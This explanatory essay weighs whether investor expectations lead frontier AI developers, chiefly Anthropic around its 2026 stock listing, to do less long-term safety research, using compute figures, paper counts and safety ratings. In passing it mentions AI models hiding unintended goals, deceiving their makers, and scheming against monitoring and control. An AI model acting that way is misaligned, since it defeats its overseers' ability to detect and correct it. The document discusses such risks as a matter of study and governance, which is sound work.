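# Whether commercial incentives crowd out long-term AI safety concerns

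## The argument and the terms it uses

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems started out with a declared concern for humanity's long-term future, but they now depend on investors who expect very large returns. Critics argue that those expectations push the companies toward launching products and away from research and precautions against severe harm from future, more capable AI. On this view, commercial incentives crowd out long-term safety work, meaning that less of it gets done than would without the pursuit of revenue. A separate criticism is that people who worry about the far future, inside and outside these companies, have overlooked what the same incentives do to workers and to an economy that machines increasingly run.

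### What frontier developers sell, and what it costs them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists five as of late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. They mostly sell access to their models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write computer code and do other paid work. Some people pay a monthly subscription, while businesses often pay based on usage.

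All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers need to train, study and run AI models, and compute is their largest expense. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $9.7 billion, including some $4.1 billion on compute for developing models and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

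Developers spend much of this money long before they earn any back. They pay for research compute several months before the resulting model goes on sale. Epoch AI found that the final training run uses only a minority of that compute, while experiments and data preparation use the rest. Spending on data centres comes even earlier. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A young company cannot cover such sums from sales, so it raises money from investors and signs multi-year contracts.

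Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported from a company filing that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion on contracts in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that $448 billion is a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

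### Two kinds of safety work

Developers use the word "safety" for activities that have little in common commercially. Product safety work makes today's products reliable and acceptable to customers, for example by training a chatbot not to produce toxic replies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lists toxicity first among the risks, along with malicious use and misinformation. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will notice a toxic reply the same day and may take its business elsewhere.

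Long-term safety work consists of research and precautions against severe harm from future, more capable AI. Suppose a developer looks for a way to detect whether a model is hiding goals its makers did not intend. Today's customers have little reason to pay extra for such a method, because it may matter only years later, when models are capable enough for hidden goals to be dangerous. If the developer publishes the method, its rivals and the general public get most of the benefit. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the parties to the transaction have little reason to take it into account.

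The distinction depends on when the benefit arrives and who receives it, not on how serious the harm is. A single project can serve both purposes.

Safety research also competes with a developer's other work for chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, building stronger models and making those models safer. Compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. For the reference scenario in a mathematical model, Gan assumes that 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to building stronger models and 5 percent to safety research. These figures are not measurements of any company, but the uses do compete in practice. Anthropic, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded what it has available.

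### How people worried about the far future came to build AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be enormously many of them, and that what people do now can predictably affect their lives. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to care about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the term in essentially this way. The loss must be permanent, so a world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, if humanity could eventually recover.

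Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which disputes one of the main arguments for that ranking. They fear that developers will build, and then lose control of, systems that are more capable than people and have goals nobody intended. People who are not longtermists can share this fear, since such a catastrophe could also kill or disempower people alive today.

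Some of those who held this fear went on to build the technology. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that ran on donations, with no "need to generate financial return". Just over three years later it announced a "capped-profit" model to "rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent", as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* recounts. Investors could make profits of up to one hundred times what they put in, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

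Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, primarily because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that November, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

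Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in September 2026 why someone worried about AI safety would start an AI company. He wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to show that a company can build carefully and also succeed commercially. People who argue that commercial incentives crowd out safety concerns are, in effect, denying that this combination is stable.

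### The argument in four premises

In standard form the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers need so much capital that they must meet investors' expectations of return.
2. Much long-term safety work earns nothing within the period that investors care about.
3. Competition punishes a company that pays for such work anyway.
4. No internal safeguard reliably overrides these pressures.

Therefore, the pursuit of returns crowds out long-term safety work.

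The argument applies even to a company whose leaders sincerely want to fund long-term safety work. Their costs are enormous, so they cannot disregard what investors want. Investors would want the work too if it paid for itself quickly, but much of it does not. If the leaders accept a lower return, a rival that skips the expense can put the money into a better model and take their customers. A board or body of trustees might have the power to insist on the work whatever it costs. The argument needs its last premise because such a body, if it functioned, would defeat the conclusion by itself.

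To support the premise about the need for capital, critics can cite Anthropic's statement to prospective investors, quoted by Rubio-Licht, that it must achieve "significant" revenue growth to meet its "substantial and growing financial obligations". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier developers, makes the claim about time horizons, describing managers as likely to put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, told Fortune more bluntly that "for the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits".

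Developers have themselves voiced the fear about competition. OpenAI's Charter, its founding statement of principles, expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites that line and warns of a race to the bottom, in which model development outpaces safeguards and safety spending, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will slow its development for safety's sake only if the rest of the industry does too.

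*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard chapter on internal safeguards, takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their account, directors fear a takeover by a bidder who promises higher profits, and wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees with scarce skills and to the technology companies that supply their compute. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that they push for profit in the shareholders' place. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of frontier developers wrote that the companies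 have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that they did not believe specially designed corporate structures were enough to change this.

### Pressure that exists and pressure that wins

The claim that commercial incentives crowd out long-term AI safety concerns has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the pursuit of returns gives frontier developers an ongoing reason to do less long-term safety work than they otherwise would. The strong version is that they actually do less, and by enough to matter.

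Both versions came up when Anthropic's shares began trading. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told reporters for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if the company makes decisions for the sake of safety that hurt its profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reasons to exert pressure. This is the weak version, a prediction about incentives that could be true even of a company that never gave way. Dario Amodei replied to such worries on the day of the listing by promising to take as long as necessary over safety. He said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". His reply denies the strong version but does not contradict the weak one, since a promise not to bend is needed only if there is pressure.

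Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, asserted something close to the strong version when he left the company in 2024. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* quotes him as saying that safety culture and processes "have taken a back seat to shiny products". Confirming or refuting this claim requires evidence about what the company did.

The two versions also require different premises. Commercial pressure exists if investors want returns and some safety work brings in none. It overrides safety concerns only if the penalty for spending on safety is heavy enough to change decisions and the safeguards fail when they are needed. Intermediate cases are also possible, since a developer might resist the pressure on some decisions and yield on others, or resist for years and then stop.

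### The charge against longtermists

The second criticism is that longtermists have neglected two consequences of the same pursuit of profit. One is labour displacement, in which machines replace human workers, causing loss of jobs or wages. The other is automated capitalism, a market economy still driven by profit in which machines do most of the work, and perhaps most of the managing and buying.

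Both follow from the business described above. An employer who pays for a model that writes code or answers customers' letters is often paying for work that a person would otherwise do. The larger the returns investors expect, the more of this work the models have to do. Just Security noted early suggestions that companies would focus on "replacing human labor rather than augmenting human capacities".

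*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, offers a general explanation of why longtermists in particular might miss this. It argues that a focus on the survival of humanity, which can seem neutral because hardly anyone favours extinction, directs attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate impacts that are harder to quantify. This focus also lets people avoid legitimate democratic questions about trade-offs. The charge about labour applies the same explanation to jobs and wages. People's interests conflict over who loses work and who owns the machines that replace it, so a philosophy that prioritises problems with little disagreement will tend to neglect these questions.

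The part of the charge about automated capitalism is in one respect more damaging than the part about job losses. Jobs lost in the next decade are a near-term harm, and a longtermist could reply that other people are better placed to deal with it. But an economy that permanently had no need of human workers would shape the long-term future, so neglecting it would be a failure by longtermism's own standard.

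Either criticism could be right even if the other is wrong. A developer could fund all the long-term safety work anyone could ask for and still put many people out of work, because a model that stays fully under its owner's control can do a bookkeeper's job as well as any other.

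## What counts as crowding out, and how to measure it

Commercial incentives crowd out long-term safety work when a developer does less of it than it would have done without commercial pressure, and the size of the effect is the difference between the two amounts. A developer could therefore expand its long-term research every year and still be crowding some of it out, if it would otherwise have expanded it faster. A cut in that research is not crowding out if the reasons are unrelated to money, such as the failure of a promising method.

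The result also depends on which hypothetical developer we compare today's developers with. A developer without investors would have far fewer chips and might have no frontier models to study. Today's developers may well do more long-term safety work than that smaller company would, because commercial money pays for their chips and researchers. But the critics' argument is about how a company divides its resources, so testing it requires a comparison with a developer that has the same staff, chips and knowledge but does not have to satisfy investors or win customers. The comparison with the smaller company is relevant to whether people worried about AI should have taken investors' money at all.

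### Four situations that people confuse

Complaints that safety is losing out can refer to different situations. Sometimes the amount of safety work falls, as when a team of 40 shrinks to 25. Sometimes the team grows, but its share of the company's effort falls because everything else grows faster. A developer can also keep the amount and share steady while moving people from long-term to product safety work, so that a "safety team" that used to study hidden goals now works on reducing toxic replies. And sometimes nothing has changed, and the complaint is that there was always too little safety work.

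A shift from long-term to product safety work is the hardest change for outsiders to detect, because the total amount of safety work and the team's name stay the same. It is also the change one would most expect from a company under commercial pressure, because customers care about product safety.

Judging that safety spending was always too low requires some standard of what would be enough. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer that has spent 5 percent since its founding falls far short of this, even though it has never cut that share. Commercial pressure could explain the low level if it was there from the start, but so could a shortage of qualified researchers or a sincere belief among the company's leaders that the risk is small.

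### Amount and share

Suppose that safety research gets 20 of a developer's 100 units of compute. Some years later, the developer has 1,000 units and gives safety research 50. The developer can truthfully say that it has more than doubled the compute for safety research, even though safety's share has fallen from 20 percent to 5 percent. If the developer would have kept the share at 20 percent without commercial pressure, safety research would now get 200 units, so the pressure has crowded out 150.

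The amount of safety research is the right measure if safety needs only a fixed quantity of work. For example, if a reliable test for hidden goals takes 500 units to develop and then works on every later model, a developer needs 25 years at 20 units a year and ten years at 50. The rest of the budget still matters, because the other 950 units a year may produce dangerous models before the ten years are up.

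The share matters more if the risk grows with capability. Larger models cost more to run and therefore more to study, and each new ability can create new ways for a model to cause harm. Safety work then has to grow along with everything else to keep up.

Gan's mathematical model of a developer's compute gives an idea of how much turns on this. In its main version, the speed at which safety knowledge accumulates depends on the share of compute that safety research receives. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because a developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share:

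speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(share ÷ 5%)

A 20 percent share of compute gives a speed of 1.5 and a 5 percent share gives a speed of 1, so the developer in the example would learn a third more slowly after its expansion. The result reverses if speed depends on the amount of compute rather than the share. If 5 units give a speed of 1, the original 20 units again give 1.5, but the later 50 units give about 2.1, which is nearly 40 percent faster.

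Gan also calculates how this affects the risk of losing control of AI. If a developer goes at full speed and keeps safety research at a constant 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when learning depends on the share and 59 percent when it depends on the amount. It is 87 percent if learning depends on the share and safety knowledge only partly carries over to stronger models. Gan took the 75 percent as an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between these figures are more informative than their level.

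What counts as crowding out, and how to measure it, depends on the type of long-term safety work. A theoretical result may hold for every later model, but developers have to repeat their tests on each new one.

Developers have been growing so fast that a safety programme's share of compute can fall quickly even if the amount stays the same. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. A safety programme that kept the same compute would have dropped to about a third of its original share after one year and about a ninth after two. The wording of a company's promise therefore matters. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research, which committed it to a fixed amount rather than a share of its later growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar divergence in responsible AI more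 broadly, where benchmarks, company policies and government institutes are all expanding but "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment".

### Compute, spending and staff

The most direct measure would be the compute that each developer gives to long-term safety work each year. The closest available figure is an estimate that Anthropic published in September 2026, which Gan cites. It put safety at about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of that year. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and one week is too short to show a trend. Anthropic also states in its stock market prospectus that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which suggests that it does not routinely keep the records needed to measure a trend.

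The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only. If research took up about 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety received a little under 4 percent of the total. A company or its critics could choose whichever denominator supports their case.

Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety. Legitimate safety research can make models more capable, and Gan treats this overlap as a major difficulty in enforcing a minimum share. Compute figures miss some work altogether, since thinking about how a future system might deceive its makers may require hardly any chips.

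Financial accounts are of limited help in measuring crowding out. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not even separate out staff costs.

Headcounts would capture the thinking that compute figures miss, but they count a researcher with ample chips the same as one with none. They also depend on job titles, so they include a safety team member who filters toxic replies but may leave out an engineer who builds safeguards on a product team.

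Testing time, the interval between finishing a model and releasing it, is easier to observe because releases have dates. Reports that developers have shortened it suggest commercial pressure, since each week of delay costs sales. But testing may also be shorter because automated tests can cover in a day what used to take people weeks. And a long testing period may consist mostly of product safety work rather than work on long-term risks.

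### Published papers

Developers reveal little about their internal budgets, so researchers have counted what the developers publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six leading American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex contained nothing from Anthropic, so the team added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

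They then picked out the work on safety and reliability in two steps. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy" in titles and abstracts removed roughly half of the papers. An OpenAI language model checked the remainder and rejected about two thirds, which left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The language model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories:

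- testing and evaluation
- alignment, which means making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions
- risks after deployment, such as addictive or manipulative products
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability, the study of how models work internally
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

For most comparisons, the team divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The team is inconsistent about which OpenAI model did the sorting, which would make the exercise harder to repeat.

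Safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 percent of those from universities, which have no shareholders. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers. After adjusting for authorship, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

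Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and long-term concerns both push companies away from studying the harm their current products do. A company has little reason to publicise faults in a product it is selling. Thinking about existential risk, in their view, treats the model itself as the source of danger and draws attention away from how people use it. This is almost the opposite of the charge that commerce crowds out long-term concerns.

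A rise in alignment papers could reflect more long-term safety work or more product development, because the alignment category includes both. It covers research on deception and power-seeking, which is mostly long-term safety work, and research on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which turned language models into products people would pay for.

Secrecy also makes paper counts a less reliable measure of safety work. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company had slowed its research releases to keep a competitive edge. If developers keep more of their findings internal, the number of safety papers can fall while the amount of safety work rises. Outsiders still lose out, because only the company that has an unpublished method can use it.

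Measurements of crowding out can depend more on how safety research is defined than on anything the companies do. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew over that period from 34 papers, or 0.5 percent, to 1,282 papers, or 6.4 percent. Nearly three quarters of it concerned interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The share of safety research therefore rose thirteenfold under the broad definition, but counting only those 28 papers would leave almost no safety research to measure. The narrow count misses relevant work, since interpretability may be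 how researchers eventually detect a deceptive model. Silva's figures also cover universities as well as companies, and leave out research that developers publish only on their own websites.

A smaller count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), compares individual companies. It covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, which a language model sorted by title alone. The share about safety fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, could be evidence of crowding out. It could also reflect more publishing by Anthropic's product teams, since the company began to sell far more products over this period. The author mentions this second explanation and warns that a blog post at one company is not equivalent to a paper at another.

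### The AI Safety Index

Outside ratings combine many kinds of evidence into a single judgement. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, chiefly from AI, and publishes the Index partly to put companies under "reputational pressure". The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in each domain from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

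| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | F | F |

The existential safety domain is the closest to long-term safety work. It covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The current harms domain overlaps more with product safety, though it also includes privacy and military use. Seven companies scored higher on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both.

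One would expect that pattern if companies put their effort into the safety work that customers notice, but it could also arise because existential safety is harder. The panel graded against an absolute standard, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control over a system more capable than its makers. Panel members called even the more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate", and questioned the reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A company could multiply its spending and still deserve a D by that standard. The grades are therefore better evidence that companies do too little existential safety work than that they do less than before.

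Changes in grades from one edition to the next are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall even if it did no less safety research. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't measure how safely a particular model behaves in use.

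### When the comparison case is missing

Nobody will ever observe a version of OpenAI or Anthropic that grew to the same size without commercial pressure. A sceptic can object that this makes the claim of crowding out untestable, but most causal claims in economics and history have the same problem, and researchers in those fields have to rely on indirect evidence.

Timing is one kind of evidence. Commercial pressure is more likely to be the cause if long-term safety work falls soon after the pressure increases, for instance when a rival launches a popular product, but not at developers whose situation stayed the same. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will allow this kind of comparison if the company publishes comparable figures for the years before and after it.

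Which work a company cuts can also indicate the cause. If the cause is commercial, long-term safety work should shrink while product safety work holds steady or grows. A general shortage of money or good researchers would probably reduce both. Using this evidence requires knowing what the teams actually do.

A company's earlier plans can serve as the missing comparison. If a developer promised a certain amount of compute for safety but did not deliver it, the promise records what its leaders once thought right. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, so the explanation they gave at the time is important.

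Decisions that cost a company money can be evidence against crowding out. Gan reports that Anthropic's prospectus says the company has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. Gan also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic keeps some compute for research when customers would pay to use it. This is weaker evidence, because most of that research goes into stronger models, which will bring in revenue later.

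Differences between companies limit how much commercial pressure can explain. Anthropic and xAI have both needed enormous amounts of capital, yet Anthropic received a C+ in the Index and xAI received an F. Something besides the need for money, perhaps the beliefs of founders and staff, must account for much of that gap, though commercial pressure may still have lowered both grades.

Internal messages and employee testimony can show directly why a company made a decision, but this evidence is lopsided. People who resign over safety have a reason to speak publicly, while those who won the argument usually stay and say nothing. Projects that nobody proposed because everyone knew the company would not pay for them leave no record.

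## How investors' expectations reach decisions inside a company

Investors seldom tell an AI company which safety tests to run, so if their expectations of return reduce long-term safety work, they do so by changing what the company can afford or what its managers and staff want. A company may worry about its next funding round, or need revenue to pay for compute it has already ordered. Its staff may own shares. Rapid growth may bring in people who care less about safety than the founders did. Once the company is publicly traded, it also has to report its results every quarter.

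Anthropic is the best case to examine, because it had to publish its finances before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, Alphabet.

### What investors paid for

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) ranks this as the largest IPO by the sum initially raised. The rocket company SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, and its total reached $85.7 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares. NPR reports that it raised another $26 billion in a private sale. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the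 biggest IPO ever* (2026).

News reports disagree about what this made the company worth. The Straits Times gives a value of about $1.75 trillion at the close, whereas *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion. The two figures probably cover different shares. Inquisitr describes the value at the offer price as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Raising that value, $1.5 trillion, in line with the share price gives about $1.76 trillion. The $1.3 trillion presumably covers only existing shares. Nolan reports that the company's value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion by late November, but part of that fall may come from switching between the two counts.

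Any of these values is justified only if Anthropic grows enormously. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated what the company would need to justify $965 billion, its valuation in its last private funding round. It would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and would have to keep 40 to 50 percent of that after the direct costs of serving customers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow five- to sevenfold in about four years. On the first day of trading, investors valued the company at roughly 80 percent more than $965 billion, so they presumably expected even more growth.

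Growth looks like the harder of PitchBook's two conditions to meet. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If that figure covers most of the direct costs, the company can afford safeguards that make each answer somewhat more expensive, such as a second model that screens for dangerous requests. Safeguards that slow its growth threaten the valuation more.

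### The next funding round

A company that will soon need more money has a reason to launch a product before it meets investors. Investors can offer a lower price for its shares or decline to invest, so they don't have to threaten anything.

Anthropic has raised money from investors many times. It closed one round in February 2026 and raised $65 billion in the next, at a $965 billion valuation. The investors included the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the asset manager Fidelity and Singapore's state investment companies GIC and Temasek, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the money would help the company meet demand and "stay at the research frontier".

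This pressure is weaker when a company has plenty of cash, and Anthropic now has a great deal. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. The listing and the private sale brought in up to $107 billion more, though part of that may have gone to existing shareholders who were also selling. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. At that rate, the $131 billion alone would last nearly two years without any revenue, although compute contracts will push costs up. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes it to a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, which used no cash.

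Anthropic therefore has little need to please investors in order to survive the next year. It needed their approval more when it was smaller, and a developer with less cash would need it more today.

### Contracts that revenue must cover

Compute contracts are a stronger source of pressure. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November lists $895 billion of commitments, which exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing whether or not it uses it. But most of its customers pay according to use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

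Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that its revenue must therefore grow "rapidly", yet it also expects its growth rate to decline.

Waiting to order compute until customers need it would reduce the risk, but it is expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter to $16.956 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of compute rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. A company that wants cheap compute has to order it years ahead, on the assumption that sales will grow.

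Suppliers can enforce these contracts in court, even against a customer with a noble purpose. But Anthropic's leaders chose to sign them as a bet on rapid growth, so they have less freedom to slow down later. The risk may also be smaller than the mismatch suggests. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and the company is offering discounts to customers who accept fixed multi-year contracts.

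Before Anthropic amended its prospectus, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for the company. That is $5.6 billion a month. If Anthropic delayed a new model by a month out of caution and this cost it a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose about $0.56 billion. Nearly all of this would come out of profit, because the compute bill would stay much the same. The loss would have roughly doubled Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, but it is less than half a percent of the cash the company held before the listing.

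The one-tenth figure is an assumption. The true cost could be lower, because most customers would keep paying for the older model during the delay. It could also be much higher if some of them moved to a rival and stayed there. Anthropic could give unused chips to safety research at almost no extra cost, but only if customer demand fell below the capacity it has available.

### Staff with shares, and new staff

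Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. That is an average of about $44 million per employee. If the total includes the co-founders' shares, the average for the other employees is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell no more than a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

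An engineer who asks for two more months of testing may now be asking colleagues to risk some of their own money, and everyone in the room can know this without a manager saying so. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that sudden wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone with several million dollars can resign over a safety decision, or oppose one, without worrying about how to pay the mortgage. Some employees may also plan to give much of their money away, but they still have an incentive to want a high share price, since their donations, even to AI safety charities, can do more good if the shares are worth more.

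Investors' expectations also affect a company through hiring, though more slowly. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but serving thousands of business customers takes salespeople, engineers and support staff, and there were never enough safety researchers to fill those jobs. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This evidence is thin, since the accounts are few and former employees may be unusually critical. But hiring could plausibly have this effect without anyone changing their mind about safety, because the people who already held these concerns become a smaller share of the company even if their number grows.

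### The dispute over Anthropic's culture

In the months before the listing, some prominent people in AI safety who had once seen Anthropic as an ally publicly broke with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". By his account, many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

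Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. Coxon, who had warned that it was reckless to keep developing advanced AI, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

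Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also bears on the protesters' worry. It sets out which safeguards the company will have in place as its models grow more capable, and one of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied to the critics that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be safer, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Daniela Amodei, its president, said at the Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies. Dario Amodei spoke there of an "obsession with safety" dating from the company's beginnings.

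Much of this disagreement is about strategy and would exist without any investors. Coxon and the protesters think that nobody should be building such systems now, while Anthropic's founders have believed since 2021 that a careful company should be among those building them. A founder with that belief and unlimited private wealth would build them too. The resignation supports the argument about commercial incentives only if the pursuit of returns caused the recklessness that Coxon alleges. The former employees' remarks about growth are less dramatic but more directly relevant to that argument.

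### Quarterly results and the share price

Before November, Anthropic could explain a poor quarter privately to a limited number of investors. Now anyone can read the figures and sell. If the company delays a model from September to October, some revenue moves into the next quarter, and shareholders may see the shortfall before they understand why.

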